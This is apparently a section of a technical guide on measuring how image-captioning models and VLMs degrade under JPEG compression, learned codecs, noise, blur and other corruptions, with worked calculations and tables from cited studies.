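Human checks are slow. Cheng and colleagues' annotators took an average of 142 seconds per pair, or about 257 hours in total. Cheng and colleagues had first tried scores from 1 to 5 but dropped them because annotators were too inconsistent. Even on pairs, annotators agreed only 78% of the time, and most of the disagreement was about which parts of the picture deserved emphasis.

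Narrower questions should reduce that kind of disagreement. For a robustness test, "Does this caption state anything false about the clean picture?" is more useful than "Which caption is better?", because a fluent caption can win a comparison even if it mentions a dog that isn't in the picture. For product photographs, checkers can compare the caption with the product's type, brand and variety, which *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) records for each picture.

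Checking a sample of the captions by hand is usually enough. If checkers find errors in 10% of 300 captions, the 95% margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points either way. That is too coarse to detect a small loss, but it will show whether an automatic score is badly wrong. Two people should check at least part of the sample independently, and the tester should publish how often they agreed. Of the 94 papers with human evaluation in Berger and colleagues' survey, only six reported agreement between annotators, and 19 reported statistical significance.

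### Which score for which caption

The choice of score can reverse a ranking even on clean pictures. Velayuthan and Tavakkoli (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions*, scored captions of 1,000 Flickr photographs with CIDEr and with the similarity between sentence vectors, which depends less on exact wording. BLIP-2's captions averaged about nine words and SmolVLM2's about 21. Their similarity scores were almost the same, 0.649 and 0.657, but BLIP-2's CIDEr was 0.48 and SmolVLM2's was 0.23. The preprint is short and loosely written, and the captions differed in more than length, but the result is what one would expect from CIDEr's formula.

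| Score | One-sentence captions | Paragraphs from current VLMs | Care with degraded images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | Good with five or more references | Poor, because length and wording dominate | Watch for changes in caption length |
| CHAIR | Good for COCO's 80 objects | Usable per object, with recall | Lucky guesses count as correct |
| CLIPScore | Good for gross errors | Poor | Score against the clean image |
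| VLM judge with references | Usable, but slower and costlier | Best automatic choice | Show the judge the clean image |
| Human check | Needed on a sample | Needed on a sample | Ask about specific errors |

CIDEr and CHAIR together are a reasonable minimum for a one-sentence captioner on COCO. For a current VLM that writes paragraphs, a judge model given reference captions, per-object CHAIR and a human check cover more of the likely errors. Asking the VLM for one short sentence would make CIDEr usable, but the test would then measure short captions, while users may be reading long ones.

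Some VLMs add headings, asterisks or numbered lists to their captions. Velayuthan and Tavakkoli removed this formatting before scoring, and a tester should do the same for captions of both clean and degraded images.

### The relative drop

With a score for each condition, the usual measure of robustness is the relative drop, which Qiu and colleagues call MMI, for MultiModal Impact score:

relative drop = (clean score − degraded score) / clean score

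Suppose captioner A falls from a CIDEr of 130 to 104 under blur, and captioner B from 100 to 90. A loses 20% and B loses 10%, so B is more robust, but A's captions of the blurred images still score higher. Because A loses a larger share of its score, stronger blur could put it behind B. If both losses doubled, A would fall to 78 and B to 80.

A relative drop depends on where the score's zero lies, so testers can't compare it across different scores. If one judge gives a captioner 0.60 on clean images and 0.48 on degraded ones, the drop is 20%. A second judge that adds 0.10 to every mark would give 0.70 and 0.58, a drop of 17% for the same captions.

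When accuracy is high, a small relative drop can mean a large increase in errors. If the share of correct captions falls from 95% to 90%, the relative drop is only about 5%, but the number of wrong captions doubles. For CHAIR, where lower is better, reporting both rates and the increase in percentage points is clearer.

The tester should also average the scores before taking the ratio. A per-image ratio is undefined when the clean caption scores zero, and images with very low clean scores produce percentages so large that they dominate the average.

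### R-Bench's absolute and relative scores

Li and colleagues use two measures. Their absolute score is simply the quality of the caption of the degraded image:

Rₐ = Score(human answer, output on degraded image)

Their relative score multiplies correctness on the clean image by the agreement between the two outputs:

Rᵣ = Score(human answer, output on clean image) × Score(output on clean image, output on degraded image)

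R-Bench ranks models by the average of the two.

The first factor in Rᵣ is there because some earlier studies measured agreement alone. Take a photograph of a kitten and a captioner that writes "a man riding a horse" for both the clean and the noisy version. The outputs agree perfectly, so by agreement alone this captioner gets full marks for robustness. Its correctness on the clean image is zero, and zero times one is zero. With every score simplified to 0 or 1, the possible cases are:

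| Clean caption | Degraded caption | Agreement | Rₐ | Rᵣ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | The same | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong | The same | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong in another way | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Real captions are partly right, which makes Rᵣ harder to interpret. It can't exceed the clean score, so it measures general quality as well as stability. A captioner with a clean score of 0.9 and an agreement of 0.7 gets 0.63, ahead of one with a clean score of 0.6 whose captions don't change. Rᵣ also doesn't depend on which part of a caption survives. If a clean caption contains one true detail and one false one, and the degraded caption keeps only one of them, correctness and agreement are each about 0.5, so Rᵣ is about 0.25 whichever detail remains.

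With long captions, agreement can also fall below 1 when the degradation has done no harm, because two accurate paragraphs about the same street can mention different things. A tester who reports Rᵣ should caption the clean images twice and measure the agreement between those two runs, which is the highest agreement the degraded images can be expected to reach. For most purposes, the relative drop, printed next to the scores it comes from, is easier to interpret.

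### What to report

A robustness result should include, for each corruption and severity level:

- the clean score and the degraded score, on the same images
- the relative drop
- the captions and scores for each single image, together with the prompt, the model version and the settings
- results from repeated runs on both the clean and the degraded images

The single-image results let other people apply a better score later, and let them look for rare failures that the average hides.

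Repeated runs are necessary because a VLM usually picks each word partly at random, so the same picture can get a better caption in one run than in another. Suppose the CIDEr of one image varies between runs with a standard deviation of 40 points (an invented figure). With 500 images and one caption for each version, this randomness alone gives the average difference a standard error of √(2 × 40² / 500), or 2.5 points, so a measured loss of 2 points could easily be due to chance. Five captions for each version reduce the standard error to 1.1 points. Always picking the most probable word removes nearly all of this variation and is sensible for finding causes, but users may be getting captions produced with random sampling.

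More runs don't remove the uncertainty about whether the 500 images are typical. To estimate that uncertainty, the tester can draw 500 images at random from the set, with repeats allowed and each image kept with its degraded copy, then recompute the loss. After a thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the results gives a margin of error for the loss.

Comparing two runs on the clean images is also the best way to avoid reading too much into single captions. If 8% of captions become clearly worse from one clean run to the next, and 11% do so from clean to blurred, blur accounts for only about three of those eleven percentage points.

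## Testing JPEG and other lossy compression

Lossy compression makes an image file smaller by discarding detail that people are unlikely to miss. Nearly every photograph that reaches a captioning model has been compressed this way at least once, usually as a JPEG. The JPEG quality setting, a number from 1 to 100, controls how much detail the encoder discards. Testers can compress images with one line of code, but they can just as easily compress them far more heavily than any image their users will send.

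Researchers compare compression methods by measuring file size in bits per pixel (bpp), the size of the compressed file in bits divided by the number of pixels. An uncompressed colour image takes 24 bpp. A COCO photograph of 640 by 480 pixels is about 922 kilobytes uncompressed and about 10 kilobytes at 0.27 bpp.

### How JPEG discards detail

A JPEG encoder works in five steps:

1. It converts the red, green and blue values of each pixel into one brightness value and two colour values. People see fine detail mostly in brightness, so the encoder usually keeps only one pair of colour values for each two-by-two square of pixels. Four pixels then need six numbers instead of twelve.
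2. It cuts the brightness values and each set of colour values into blocks of 8 by 8.
3. It applies a cosine transform, which rewrites the 64 values in a block as 64 coefficients. Each coefficient is the strength of one wave pattern, from a flat tone through broad gradients to a fine checkerboard.
4. It divides each coefficient by a step size and rounds the result to a whole number.
5. It packs the whole numbers without further loss, using short codes for common values and for long runs of zeros.

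The transform in the third step is

F(u,v) = ¼ C(u) C(v) Σₓ Σᵧ f(x,y) cos[(2x+1)uπ/16] cos[(2y+1)vπ/16]

where f(x,y) is the value at column x and row y of the block, minus 128. The numbers u and v, from 0 to 7, count the half-waves across and down the block. C(0) is 1/√2, and C is 1 for every other number. Apart from tiny rounding errors, a decoder can reverse the transform exactly, so the serious loss comes from the rounding in step 4 and from the colour values dropped in step 1.

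A coefficient of 37 might have a step size of 16 at quality 50. The encoder divides 37 by 16 to get 2.3 and rounds it to 2, and the decoder multiplies 2 by 16 to get 32. At quality 10 the step size is 80, so the result is 0.46, which rounds to 0, and the pattern that the coefficient represents disappears from the block. The same happens to any coefficient smaller than half its step size.

The step sizes are larger for finer patterns. The JPEG standard's example table for brightness, which many encoders use at quality 50, has steps ranging from 10 for one of the broadest patterns to 121 for one of the finest. Small print needs fine patterns because its strokes are only a pixel or two wide, so it is among the first details to degrade as compression increases, along with fur, fabric and distant faces. The outline of a bus is mostly broad patterns and stays visible at much heavier compression.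 Small patches of colour also bleed into their surroundings, since one block of colour values usually covers 16 by 16 pixels.

Strong compression adds false detail too. Neighboring blocks no longer match at their borders, so a faint grid appears across the picture, and ripples form around letters and other sharp edges. A captioner can make mistakes because a detail is missing or because such grids and ripples were rare in its training images.

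The JPEG standard doesn't define the quality number. The widely used libjpeg software multiplies the example table by 50/Q when the quality Q is below 50, and by 2 − Q/50 above that. Other encoders use other tables, and some keep all the colour values at high quality, so a tester should name the encoder as well as the number. Every JPEG file stores its step sizes in the header, so a tester with a few hundred real uploads can read them and copy them exactly.

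### Three ranges of quality

Published tests fall into three largely separate ranges of JPEG quality. The last column shows what the same coefficient of 37 becomes under libjpeg's rule.

| Quality | Where testers have used it | What it resembles | 37 becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 to 90 | Checks on whether compression reorders models | Ordinary saving and sharing | 36 to 40 |
| 7 to 25 | ImageNet-C, the classification benchmark | Visibly blocky pictures | 32 at quality 25, 0 at quality 7 |
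| 1 to 6 | Tests of extreme compression | Very little in ordinary use | 0 |

JPEG quality settings from 70 to 90 are the closest to those used in ordinary photo sharing. Pillow, a widely used Python image library, saves JPEGs at quality 75 by default, and a photograph at that setting looks fine to most people. Messaging and social media services use their own settings, change them without notice and often shrink the picture as well, so files from the service itself are better evidence than any general figure.

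Changing the JPEG quality setting can change which model scores higher. In *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, Feng, Lian and colleagues (2025) gave nine VLMs photographs with two marked points and asked which point was closer to the camera. They compared their default compression with JPEG qualities 70, 80 and 90, and the models' ranking shifted considerably, even for commercial models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro. On MME, a general test of perception and knowledge, the same changes produced only one swap in the ranking.

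The depth result is less serious than it sounds, because Feng and colleagues report ranks for the JPEG test, not accuracies, and the models were nearly tied to begin with. The models' default scores are consistent with a set of 85 questions, on which seven of the nine models got between 60 and 66 right, so a few changed answers are enough to reorder those seven. The study also didn't have the models write captions. MME is probably the better guide to a caption's main content, and the depth questions to its finest details.

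The most complete series of JPEG qualities tested on captioning comes from a small Japanese study, *画像キャプション生成における JPEG圧縮への頑健性の改善* ("Improving robustness to JPEG compression in image captioning"), by Endo, Yang and Okazaki (2023). They trained Show, Attend and Tell on ordinary COCO images and tested it on 5,000 others at 12 qualities. They scored the captions with BLEU-4, which measures how many of a caption's sequences of one to four words also occur in the human captions.

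| JPEG quality | BLEU-4 | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|
| Original file | 26.9 | |
| 80 | 26.9 | 0% |
| 61 | 26.9 | 0% |
| 41 | 26.4 | 2% |
| 22 | 26.0 | 3% |
| 10 | 24.1 | 10% |
| 7 | 21.9 | 19% |
| 5 | 18.4 | 32% |
| 2 | 11.9 | 56% |

The captioning score is flat down to about JPEG quality 60 and drops steeply below 10. Tests at quality 80 and quality 5 can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about the same captioner, and both can be correct. Between quality 61 and 22, the score varies by a few tenths of a point, so it is uncertain exactly where the loss begins.

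Endo and colleagues also tested the captioner's image encoder, a small network called ResNet-18, alone on labelling ImageNet pictures, and its performance fell more than the captioner's. Its accuracy fell by 14% at quality 10 and by 78% at quality 2. The pictures and the task were different, but the captioner surely lost less partly because a caption can score points without much help from the image. For example, "A man standing in a" matches the human captions of many photographs. Much of the captioner's score of 11.9 at quality 2 may therefore come from stock phrases.

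### Eleven codecs and nine models

The largest test of VLMs on compressed images is Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Enhancing VLM for Compressed Image Understanding*. It covers 11 codecs (methods of compressing and decompressing images) at four file sizes each, nine open VLMs with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and over a million compressed images. The codecs are of three kinds:

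- Traditional: JPEG, plus HM and VTM, the reference software for two video standards that can also compress single images.
- Learned: ELIC, TCM and MLICpp, neural networks that developers trained to reproduce the original pixels from a small file.
- Generative: HiFiC, MS-ILLM, DiffEIC, RDEIC and StableCodec, whose decoders fill in plausible detail that the file doesn't contain.

Zhang and colleagues tested models from the Qwen, InternVL3 and Janus-Pro families on seven tasks, including captioning 5,000 COCO images, answering yes-or-no questions about objects (POPE), answering multiple-choice questions (SEEDBench) and reading text (OCRBench). They were interested in very small files, so they set JPEG quality to 1, 3, 5 and 6.

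Only one of the nine models, Qwen-Chat-7B from 2023, has caption scores. The table shows these CIDEr scores for the largest and smallest files of four codecs.

| Codec | Largest files | CIDEr | Smallest files | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG | 0.27 bpp | 83.09 | 0.19 bpp | 56.37 |
| ELIC (learned) | 0.26 bpp | 95.73 | 0.06 bpp | 81.56 |
| MS-ILLM (generative) | 0.17 bpp | 96.66 | 0.01 bpp | 53.11 |
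| RDEIC (generative) | 0.12 bpp | 97.84 | 0.03 bpp | 89.30 |

JPEG does poorly in this comparison. RDEIC scores higher at 0.03 bits per pixel (bpp) than JPEG does at 0.27 bpp, and ELIC at 0.06 bpp nearly matches JPEG's best score.

To calculate relative drops, we need the score on uncompressed images, which Zhang and colleagues plot but don't give as a number. We can estimate it from their tables by adding each codec's average loss over its range of file sizes (26.79 points for JPEG) to its average score. This gives about 97 for JPEG, ELIC and RDEIC. A separate run of what appears to be the same model scored 98.9 on 5,000 uncompressed COCO images. With an uncompressed score of 97 to 99, the relative drop for JPEG is about 15% at quality 6 and a little over 40% at quality 1.

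JPEG files hardly shrink between quality 3 (0.20 bpp) and quality 1 (0.19 bpp). Baseline JPEG stores each step size in a single byte, so no step can exceed 255, and under libjpeg's rule nearly all of them reach that limit by quality 3. At quality 1, the average brightness of a block can take only about nine values. Qualities 1 to 3 are therefore almost the same test, and a tester who wants evenly spaced severity levels should not use all three.

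The results for the other tasks suggest which details captions lose at these qualities. MME has separate yes-or-no questions for each kind of content, scored out of 200, and random guessing would earn about 75. When JPEG quality fell from 6 to 1, Qwen-Chat-7B's scores fell from 163 to 146 for recognising scenes and from 147 to 138 for colours. Its score for counting objects fell from 108 to 77, and its score for recognising landmarks fell from 108 to 67, which is no better than guessing. Some of these scores come from only 30 images, so small differences mean little. But a captioner with this pattern would still recognise a city street when it could no longer count the people or name the cathedral.

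Newer models can lose more from JPEG compression than older ones. On SEEDBench, it lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score by an average of 18.0 points, Qwen-Chat-7B's by 9.9 and Janus-Pro-7B's by 7.2. The better models mostly kept their lead on compressed images, so their larger losses may just mean that they had been using detail the weaker models missed. More parameters didn't consistently reduce the loss. InternVL3 lost 10.3 points with 1 billion parameters, 11.6 with 2 billion and 10.1 with 8 billion. The caption losses of Qwen-Chat-7B are therefore a poor estimate for a current captioner, which could lose more or less.

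### Good caption scores, lost text

At 0.12 bpp, RDEIC's CIDEr score for captions is within about a point of the score on clean images, which suggests very little loss if CIDEr is the only measure. OCRBench, a set of 1,000 questions about text in images, gives a very different result for the same model.

| Version of the images | CIDEr on COCO | Correct answers on OCRBench |
|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed (estimated) | 97 to 99 | 470 to 490 |
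| ELIC, larger files | 95.73 (0.26 bpp) | 467 (0.28 bpp) |
| RDEIC, largest files | 97.84 (0.12 bpp) | 327 (0.11 bpp) |
| ELIC, smaller files | 88.33 (0.10 bpp) | 336 (0.12 bpp) |
| JPEG, quality 6 | 83.09 (0.27 bpp) | 311 (0.62 bpp) |

Captions of RDEIC's images score higher on CIDEr than captions of ELIC's larger files, although the model gives 140 fewer correct text-reading answers on RDEIC's images. Compared with the uncompressed images, RDEIC lowers the text-reading score by about 30% and the caption score by about 1%.

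Generative decoding does not explain all of this, because ELIC's larger files are more than twice the size of RDEIC's. At about the same size, the two codecs do almost equally badly on text, with scores of 336 and 327. RDEIC's caption score at that size is much better, at 97.84 against 88.33 for ELIC. Its decoder restores convincing fur, leaves and faces, which is most of what a COCO caption needs, but it cannot restore a phone number that the file no longer contains.

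Other generative codecs are far worse at preserving text. StableCodec compression lowered the OCRBench score of GPT-4o, the only commercial model in the study, by an average of 557 points, compared with 83 for ELIC. The compressed images can also look sharp, with crisp, letter-like shapes that a captioner might read as false text. When a JPEG is blurred, the captioner can more easily report that a label is unreadable. Zhang and colleagues counted correct answers, so their results can't confirm whether the sharp images lead to false readings.

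CIDEr misses text lost to compression because it compares captions with COCO's human captions, which seldom quote any text. A compression test for an accessibility product therefore needs its own set of pictures with readable text, such as labels, signs and screens. For each picture, the tester lists the words that matter and counts how many the caption gets right, leaves out or gets wrong. OCRBench uses direct questions, so it measures whether the model can still read the text, not whether an ordinary caption would mention it.

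The bpp figures for JPEG in this table also differ, although the quality setting is the same. Letters have more sharp edges than landscapes, so they take more bits to compress. OCRBench also has some very small images, and the fixed JPEG header makes up a large share of their file size. A bpp figure therefore applies only to the set of images it comes from.

Image-quality metrics can be as misleading as an average caption score. Zhang and colleagues compared several metrics with the models' scores. PSNR, which compares two images pixel by pixel, tracked text reading relatively well. For most of the general tasks, DISTS or FID, which compare textures and other higher-level features, matched the scores best. A developer who picks a codec by its DISTS score could easily choose one that produces attractive images but makes labels illegible.

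### Lost information and unfamiliar damage

When a captioning model fails on a compressed image, either compression removed the detail it needed, or the detail is still there but the model can't use it because the image looks unlike its training images. A better model can fix the second problem, but lost detail requires a better file. To tell the two apart, Zhang and colleagues retrain the model on compressed images and test it again.

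Write L(X, θ) for the score of a model with parameters θ on the original images X, and X̂ for the compressed images. Let θ* be the parameters that give the best possible score on the compressed images. The total loss is L(X, θ) − L(X̂, θ). Subtracting and adding L(X̂, θ*) splits it in two:

L(X, θ) − L(X̂, θ) = [L(X, θ) − L(X̂, θ*)] + [L(X̂, θ*) − L(X̂, θ)]

The first bracket is the information gap, the loss that remains after the best retraining. The second is the generalization gap, the loss that retraining removes.

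Qwen2.5-VL was tested with three codecs, including JPEG. On yes-or-no questions about objects, it scored 86.21 with the original images and 49.92 with JPEG images, a loss of 36.29 points. After retraining on JPEG images, it scored 79.40. The 29.48 points recovered by retraining are the generalization gap, and the remaining 6.81 are the information gap.

| Task and codec | Total loss | Information gap | Generalization gap |
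|---|---|---|---|
| Object questions, JPEG | 36.29 | 6.81 | 29.48 |
| Object questions, ELIC | 9.80 | 3.90 | 5.90 |
| Object questions, MS-ILLM | 24.81 | 12.19 | 12.62 |
| SEEDBench, JPEG | 13.25 | 9.50 | 3.75 |
| SEEDBench, ELIC | 8.53 | 4.33 | 4.20 |
| SEEDBench, MS-ILLM | 17.68 | 15.26 | 2.42 |

Retraining recovered 81% of the performance lost to JPEG compression on object questions, but only 28% on SEEDBench. This may be because a model can learn to recognise a dog in a blocky picture. SEEDBench also asks about counts, positions and written text, and compression removes some of the detail needed to answer those questions.

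Zhang and colleagues warn that the measured information gap is only an upper bound. Nobody can find the true θ*, so they used the best parameters from one training run. A longer run or a better method might recover more, which would make the information gap smaller and the generalization gap larger. Some of the 9.5 points that this retraining failed to recover on SEEDBench may therefore still be recoverable.

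The 29.48 points also need careful interpretation because the object questions use an F1 score, which falls steeply when a model answers "no" too often, even if many of those answers are right. If heavy JPEG damage makes the model answer "no" in uncertain cases, retraining could raise the score a lot by making it answer "yes" more often, even if its object recognition improved only modestly. The JPEG loss is also about twice the average for this model family over qualities 1 to 6, so it must come from the harsh end of the range.

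The results of Endo and colleagues allow the same calculation for captions, which none of these figures cover. They retrained both the encoder and the captioner with extra copies of the training images compressed at quality 2. On test images at quality 2, BLEU-4 rose from 11.9 to 25.4, while the score on the original images stayed about the same. Before retraining, compression had lowered the score by 15.0 points from 26.9 on clean images. Retraining recovered 13.5 of those points, so at most 1.5 were due to lost information. Adding compressed images only to the encoder's training gave 24.5, so most of the loss came from the encoder.

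A picture at quality 2 still contains nearly everything needed for the captions that Show, Attend and Tell writes, which are short, general and mostly about large objects. Blocks with almost no fine detail are enough for "a man riding a wave". A current VLM that tries to read the name on the surfboard would lose much more information that retraining cannot recover. How much of the loss retraining can recover depends on what the caption has to contain, so a tester should calculate it separately for text, counts and main objects.

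A developer running a service can use this split to choose a fix. If most of the loss comes from the information gap, the app should upload a larger file. If most of it comes from the generalization gap, the developer can train on compressed images or add an adapter like the one Zhang and colleagues built for the vision encoder.

### Whether a model can tell that a picture is damaged

A captioner could warn its reader about a badly compressed picture if it noticed the damage. In *Just Noticeable Difference for Large Multimodal Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2025) measured how strong the compression must be before a model reports it. The just-noticeable difference is an old idea from research on human vision, where it means the smallest change a person can detect.

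They showed each model an original photograph next to a copy, starting with the mildest compression and making it stronger, and asked whether there was a noticeable difference. To count, the model had to answer "yes" at three consecutive levels, with an explanation that didn't contradict the answer. The test used about 500 photographs, 20 models and, for comparison, 12 people. Their levels run from 1 to 100 and equal 101 minus the JPEG quality, so the averages convert as follows:

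| Viewer | JPEG quality at which it first reports a difference |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57 |
| InternVL2.5-78B | 55 |
| People | 48 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 24 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 11 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 3 |

Three of these models reported a difference at milder compression than people did, but this doesn't prove that they are better at detecting compression. The people watched for flicker as the picture changed, while the models received two still images. A model inclined to answer "yes" would also look sensitive. The low end of the table is easier to interpret. Qwen2.5-VL-72B and several other models, all from 2025 or earlier, reported no difference even when compression reduced a photograph to coarse blocks.

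Compression can change a model's answers even when the model reports no difference between the original and compressed images. Qwen2.5-VL-7B reported no difference until quality fell to about 3, yet JPEG compression at qualities 1 to 6 lowered its score on the yes-or-no object questions of Zhang and colleagues by an average of 18 points. In the depth test by Feng and colleagues, models changed their answers at qualities of 70 and above, where neither people nor any model in the table reports a difference on average. Testers therefore can't use the just-noticeable difference as a safe limit for compression and have to compare the captions directly.

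The test was also easier than real use, because the model had the original for comparison and a question that pointed it to the problem. Someone who uploads a compressed photograph of a medicine packet supplies neither. A model that can't detect the damage with both versions side by side is unlikely to mention it in a caption when it has only the damaged one. A service can check more reliably by reading the step sizes in the file's header before captioning and asking for a better copy when they are very large. That check fails if another program has saved the damaged picture again at high quality, because the new header describes only the last save.

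## Testing noise, blur, weather and lighting

Compression damages a picture after the camera has taken it. Noise, blur, weather and bad lighting degrade it earlier, so a service can't recover the lost detail by asking for a larger file. Testers imitate these faults with the ImageNet-C programs. Two studies from 2022 and 2023 ran nearly the same programs on COCO captioning, which makes it possible to compare corruptions on one task. Qiu and colleagues list their settings from the mildest level to the strongest:

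- Gaussian noise adds a random amount to every pixel, with a standard deviation of 8% to 38% of the full brightness range. Impulse noise turns 3% to 27% of the pixels into extreme values. Shot noise imitates the random arrival of light, and speckle noise is stronger in bright areas.
- Defocus blur spreads each pixel over a disc with a radius of 3 to 10 pixels, and motion blur smears it along a line. Zoom blur averages copies of the picture enlarged by up to 11% (mildest) or 33% (strongest). Glass blur swaps pixels with others a few pixels away.
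- Snow, frost and fog cover the scene with white streaks, ice crystals or haze.
- The brightness program makes the picture lighter, and the contrast program reduces its contrast to between 40% and 5% of the original.
- Elastic distortion bends small regions. Pixelation shrinks the picture to between 60% and 25% of its size and enlarges it again. Style transfer repaints it with the textures of another picture.

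### Seventeen corruptions on one captioning task

Qiu and colleagues ran all 17 on BLIP and on GRIT, a 2022 model built for captioning. *Benchmarking Robustness of Adaptation Methods on Pre-trained Vision-Language Models* (Chen, Gu and colleagues, 2023) used CLIP-BART, which joins CLIP's image encoder to the language model BART. It compared 11 ways of training CLIP-BART for captioning and other tasks, and the table shows the results for ordinary fine-tuning. The figures are relative drops in CIDEr, calculated from the scores in the two appendices. The CIDEr scores on clean images were 133.3 for BLIP, 144.0 for GRIT and 115.0 for CLIP-BART.

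| Corruption | BLIP | GRIT | CLIP-BART, mean of five levels | CLIP-BART, strongest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom blur | 66% | 61% | 49% | 68% |
| Pixelation | 49% | 58% | 25% | 46% |
| Style transfer | 48% | 46% | | |
| Motion blur | 37% | 20% | 16% | 34% |
| Defocus blur | 31% | 17% | 12% | 25% |
| Snow | 28% | 18% | 29% | 37% |
| Elastic distortion | 27% | 23% | 15% | 37% |
| Low contrast | 26% | 11% | 16% | 44% |
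| Gaussian noise | 25% | 18% | 12% | 29% |
| Impulse noise | 24% | 18% | 14% | 29% |
| Shot noise | 22% | 18% | 12% | 26% |
| Frost | 16% | 9% | 26% | 37% |
| Fog | 13% | 5% | 11% | 26% |
| Speckle noise | 13% | 11% | 9% | 18% |
| JPEG, quality 25 to 7 | 9% | 9% | 5% | 12% |
| Brightness | 6% | 4% | 4% | 9% |
| Glass blur | 4% | 3% | 22% | 43% |

Zoom blur did the most harm to all three models, while brightness and JPEG compression did little. The effects of most other corruptions varied by model. GRIT lost only about half as much as BLIP to motion and defocus blur, but it lost more to pixelation. BLIP scored 68.6 on pixelated images against GRIT's 60.0, despite scoring lower on clean images. Glass blur was the mildest corruption for BLIP and GRIT but one of the worst for CLIP-BART.

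In their appendix, Qiu and colleagues report average CIDEr drops of 30.1% for BLIP and 25.0% for GRIT, but they divided the sum of 17 scores by 18. The correct drops are 26.0% and 20.5%. They don't say which severity levels the captioning scores cover, but they presumably averaged all five, as they did for their image-text matching tests.

The size of the drop also depends heavily on the caption score. BLIP's average loss is 26% by CIDEr but only 12% by ROUGE-L, which measures the longest sequence of words that a caption shares with a human one in the same order, gaps allowed. Qiu and colleagues found CIDEr the most sensitive of their scores and consider this an advantage. The scores probably differ because captioners lose specific nouns first when pictures are degraded. CIDEr gives those nouns the most weight, while ROUGE-L still gives credit for generic wording such as "A man standing in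 front of a".

Ten volunteers checked whether the pictures still showed what the captions described. Each looked at 5,000 pairs of picture and caption, with either the picture or the caption altered, and they accepted 99% of the pairs as matching. That is reassuring for the set as a whole. But the figure combines results for every corruption and for the altered captions, and a person can accept a pair without being able to make out every object the caption mentions. We therefore can't tell from it how many of the most heavily zoom-blurred pictures people could still have captioned from scratch.

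### From mild to strong

Chen and colleagues report each severity level separately, which is more useful to a tester than an average. These are CLIP-BART's relative drops in CIDEr:

| Corruption | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoom blur | 26% | 40% | 53% | 61% | 68% |
| Snow | 12% | 23% | 30% | 44% | 37% |
| Glass blur | 2% | 7% | 24% | 32% | 43% |
| Low contrast | 2% | 4% | 9% | 20% | 44% |
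| Motion blur | 3% | 6% | 12% | 24% | 34% |
| Gaussian noise | 2% | 5% | 9% | 16% | 29% |
| Brightness | 1% | 2% | 2% | 5% | 9% |

The mildest zoom blur lowered performance slightly more than the strongest defocus blur. When a picture is enlarged by 11%, a point 300 pixels from the centre moves outwards by 33 pixels, and at 33% it moves by 99 pixels. Defocus blur never spreads a pixel by more than 10 pixels. Zoom blur has the largest effect in the table at least partly because its settings blur the picture so heavily away from the centre.

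Zoom blur, which occurs when the camera zooms or moves quickly towards the subject while the shutter is open, is also rare. Motion blur and missed focus matter far more for photographs from a hand-held phone. A developer who spent a month making a captioner resistant to zoom blur because it topped the benchmarks would probably have wasted most of that time.

A corruption's ranking can depend heavily on the level tested. Low contrast is among the mildest corruptions at level 1 and among the worst at level 5, but level 5 keeps only 5% of the original contrast, which squeezes everything from black to white into about 13 of the 256 brightness values. Harm also doesn't always increase with the level, as snow did more harm at level 4 than at level 5.

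Only the first two or three noise levels are relevant to most photographs, and the loss at those levels is under 10%. Noise with a standard deviation of 38% of the brightness range makes an image look like the picture on a badly tuned analogue television.

None of these programs imitates a dark room, although bad lighting is one of the most common faults in real pictures. The brightness program only makes pictures lighter. Software can darken a finished photograph, but in VLM-RobustBench this lowered the VLMs' scores very little, even at full strength. It is also an easier test than real dim light. A phone in a dim room collects little light, which makes the picture noisy, and it keeps the shutter open longer, which blurs anything that moves. In R-Bench, GPT-4o trailed people furthest on the group of faults that includes darkness. A more realistic software test would add motion blur, darken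 the picture, add noise and compress it, in that order.

### The disagreement over glass blur

Severity explains part of the gap. Chen and colleagues report only severity level 5 in their main results, where glass blur reduced CLIP-BART's performance by 43%. Averaged over five levels, the drop is 21.5%, still more than five times BLIP's.

Qiu and colleagues' results are evidence against CLIP's image encoder being unusually sensitive to glass blur. They also tested CLIP on matching captions to pictures, and glass blur lowered its total score on COCO from 394.5 to 391.6, less than 1%. This task is easier than captioning and the version of CLIP may differ, but if the encoder had a special weakness, glass blur should have lowered the score more.

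Image size is a better candidate, but it doesn't explain the pattern alone either. CLIP-BART takes images of 224 by 224 pixels. If Chen and colleagues shrank the photographs before scrambling the pixels, each swap covered a larger part of the scene than it would in a full-sized COCO photograph. But defocus blur, motion blur and noise also work at the scale of pixels, so they should also have hurt CLIP-BART more than BLIP, and they hurt it less.

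The remaining possible explanation is how the program handled the photographs. In the same appendix, Qiu and colleagues list the accuracy of 14 image classifiers on corrupted ImageNet pictures. Their average accuracy was 75% with altered brightness, 45% with zoom blur and 47% with glass blur. Glass blur was therefore one of the worst corruptions on ImageNet, yet the same study found it almost harmless on COCO. A program written for small pictures of a fixed size could cause this difference, for instance by scrambling only one corner of a larger photograph.

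Qiu and colleagues' SSIM scores are one piece of evidence that doesn't fit. SSIM measures how similar the corrupted pictures were to the originals, and identical images score 1. At the strongest level, the score was 0.32 for glass blur and 0.36 for zoom blur. A picture with one scrambled corner would score much higher. They may have measured SSIM on different copies from those the models captioned, but we can't tell from the published figures.

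Either way, it isn't safe to conclude that glass blur is harmless, since even the mild form hurt the newer VLMs that Saxena and colleagues tested. The episode is also a good reason to take ten minutes to look at a few dozen corrupted files before running anything.

### Why some corruptions do more harm

Qiu and colleagues propose that the worst corruptions misdirect the model's attention. They applied Grad-CAM, which highlights the parts of an image that most influenced a given word, to BLIP. When they brightened a picture, the highlighted areas were still on the right objects. When they applied zoom blur or pixelation, the areas for "door" and "glasses" were on the wrong parts of the image.

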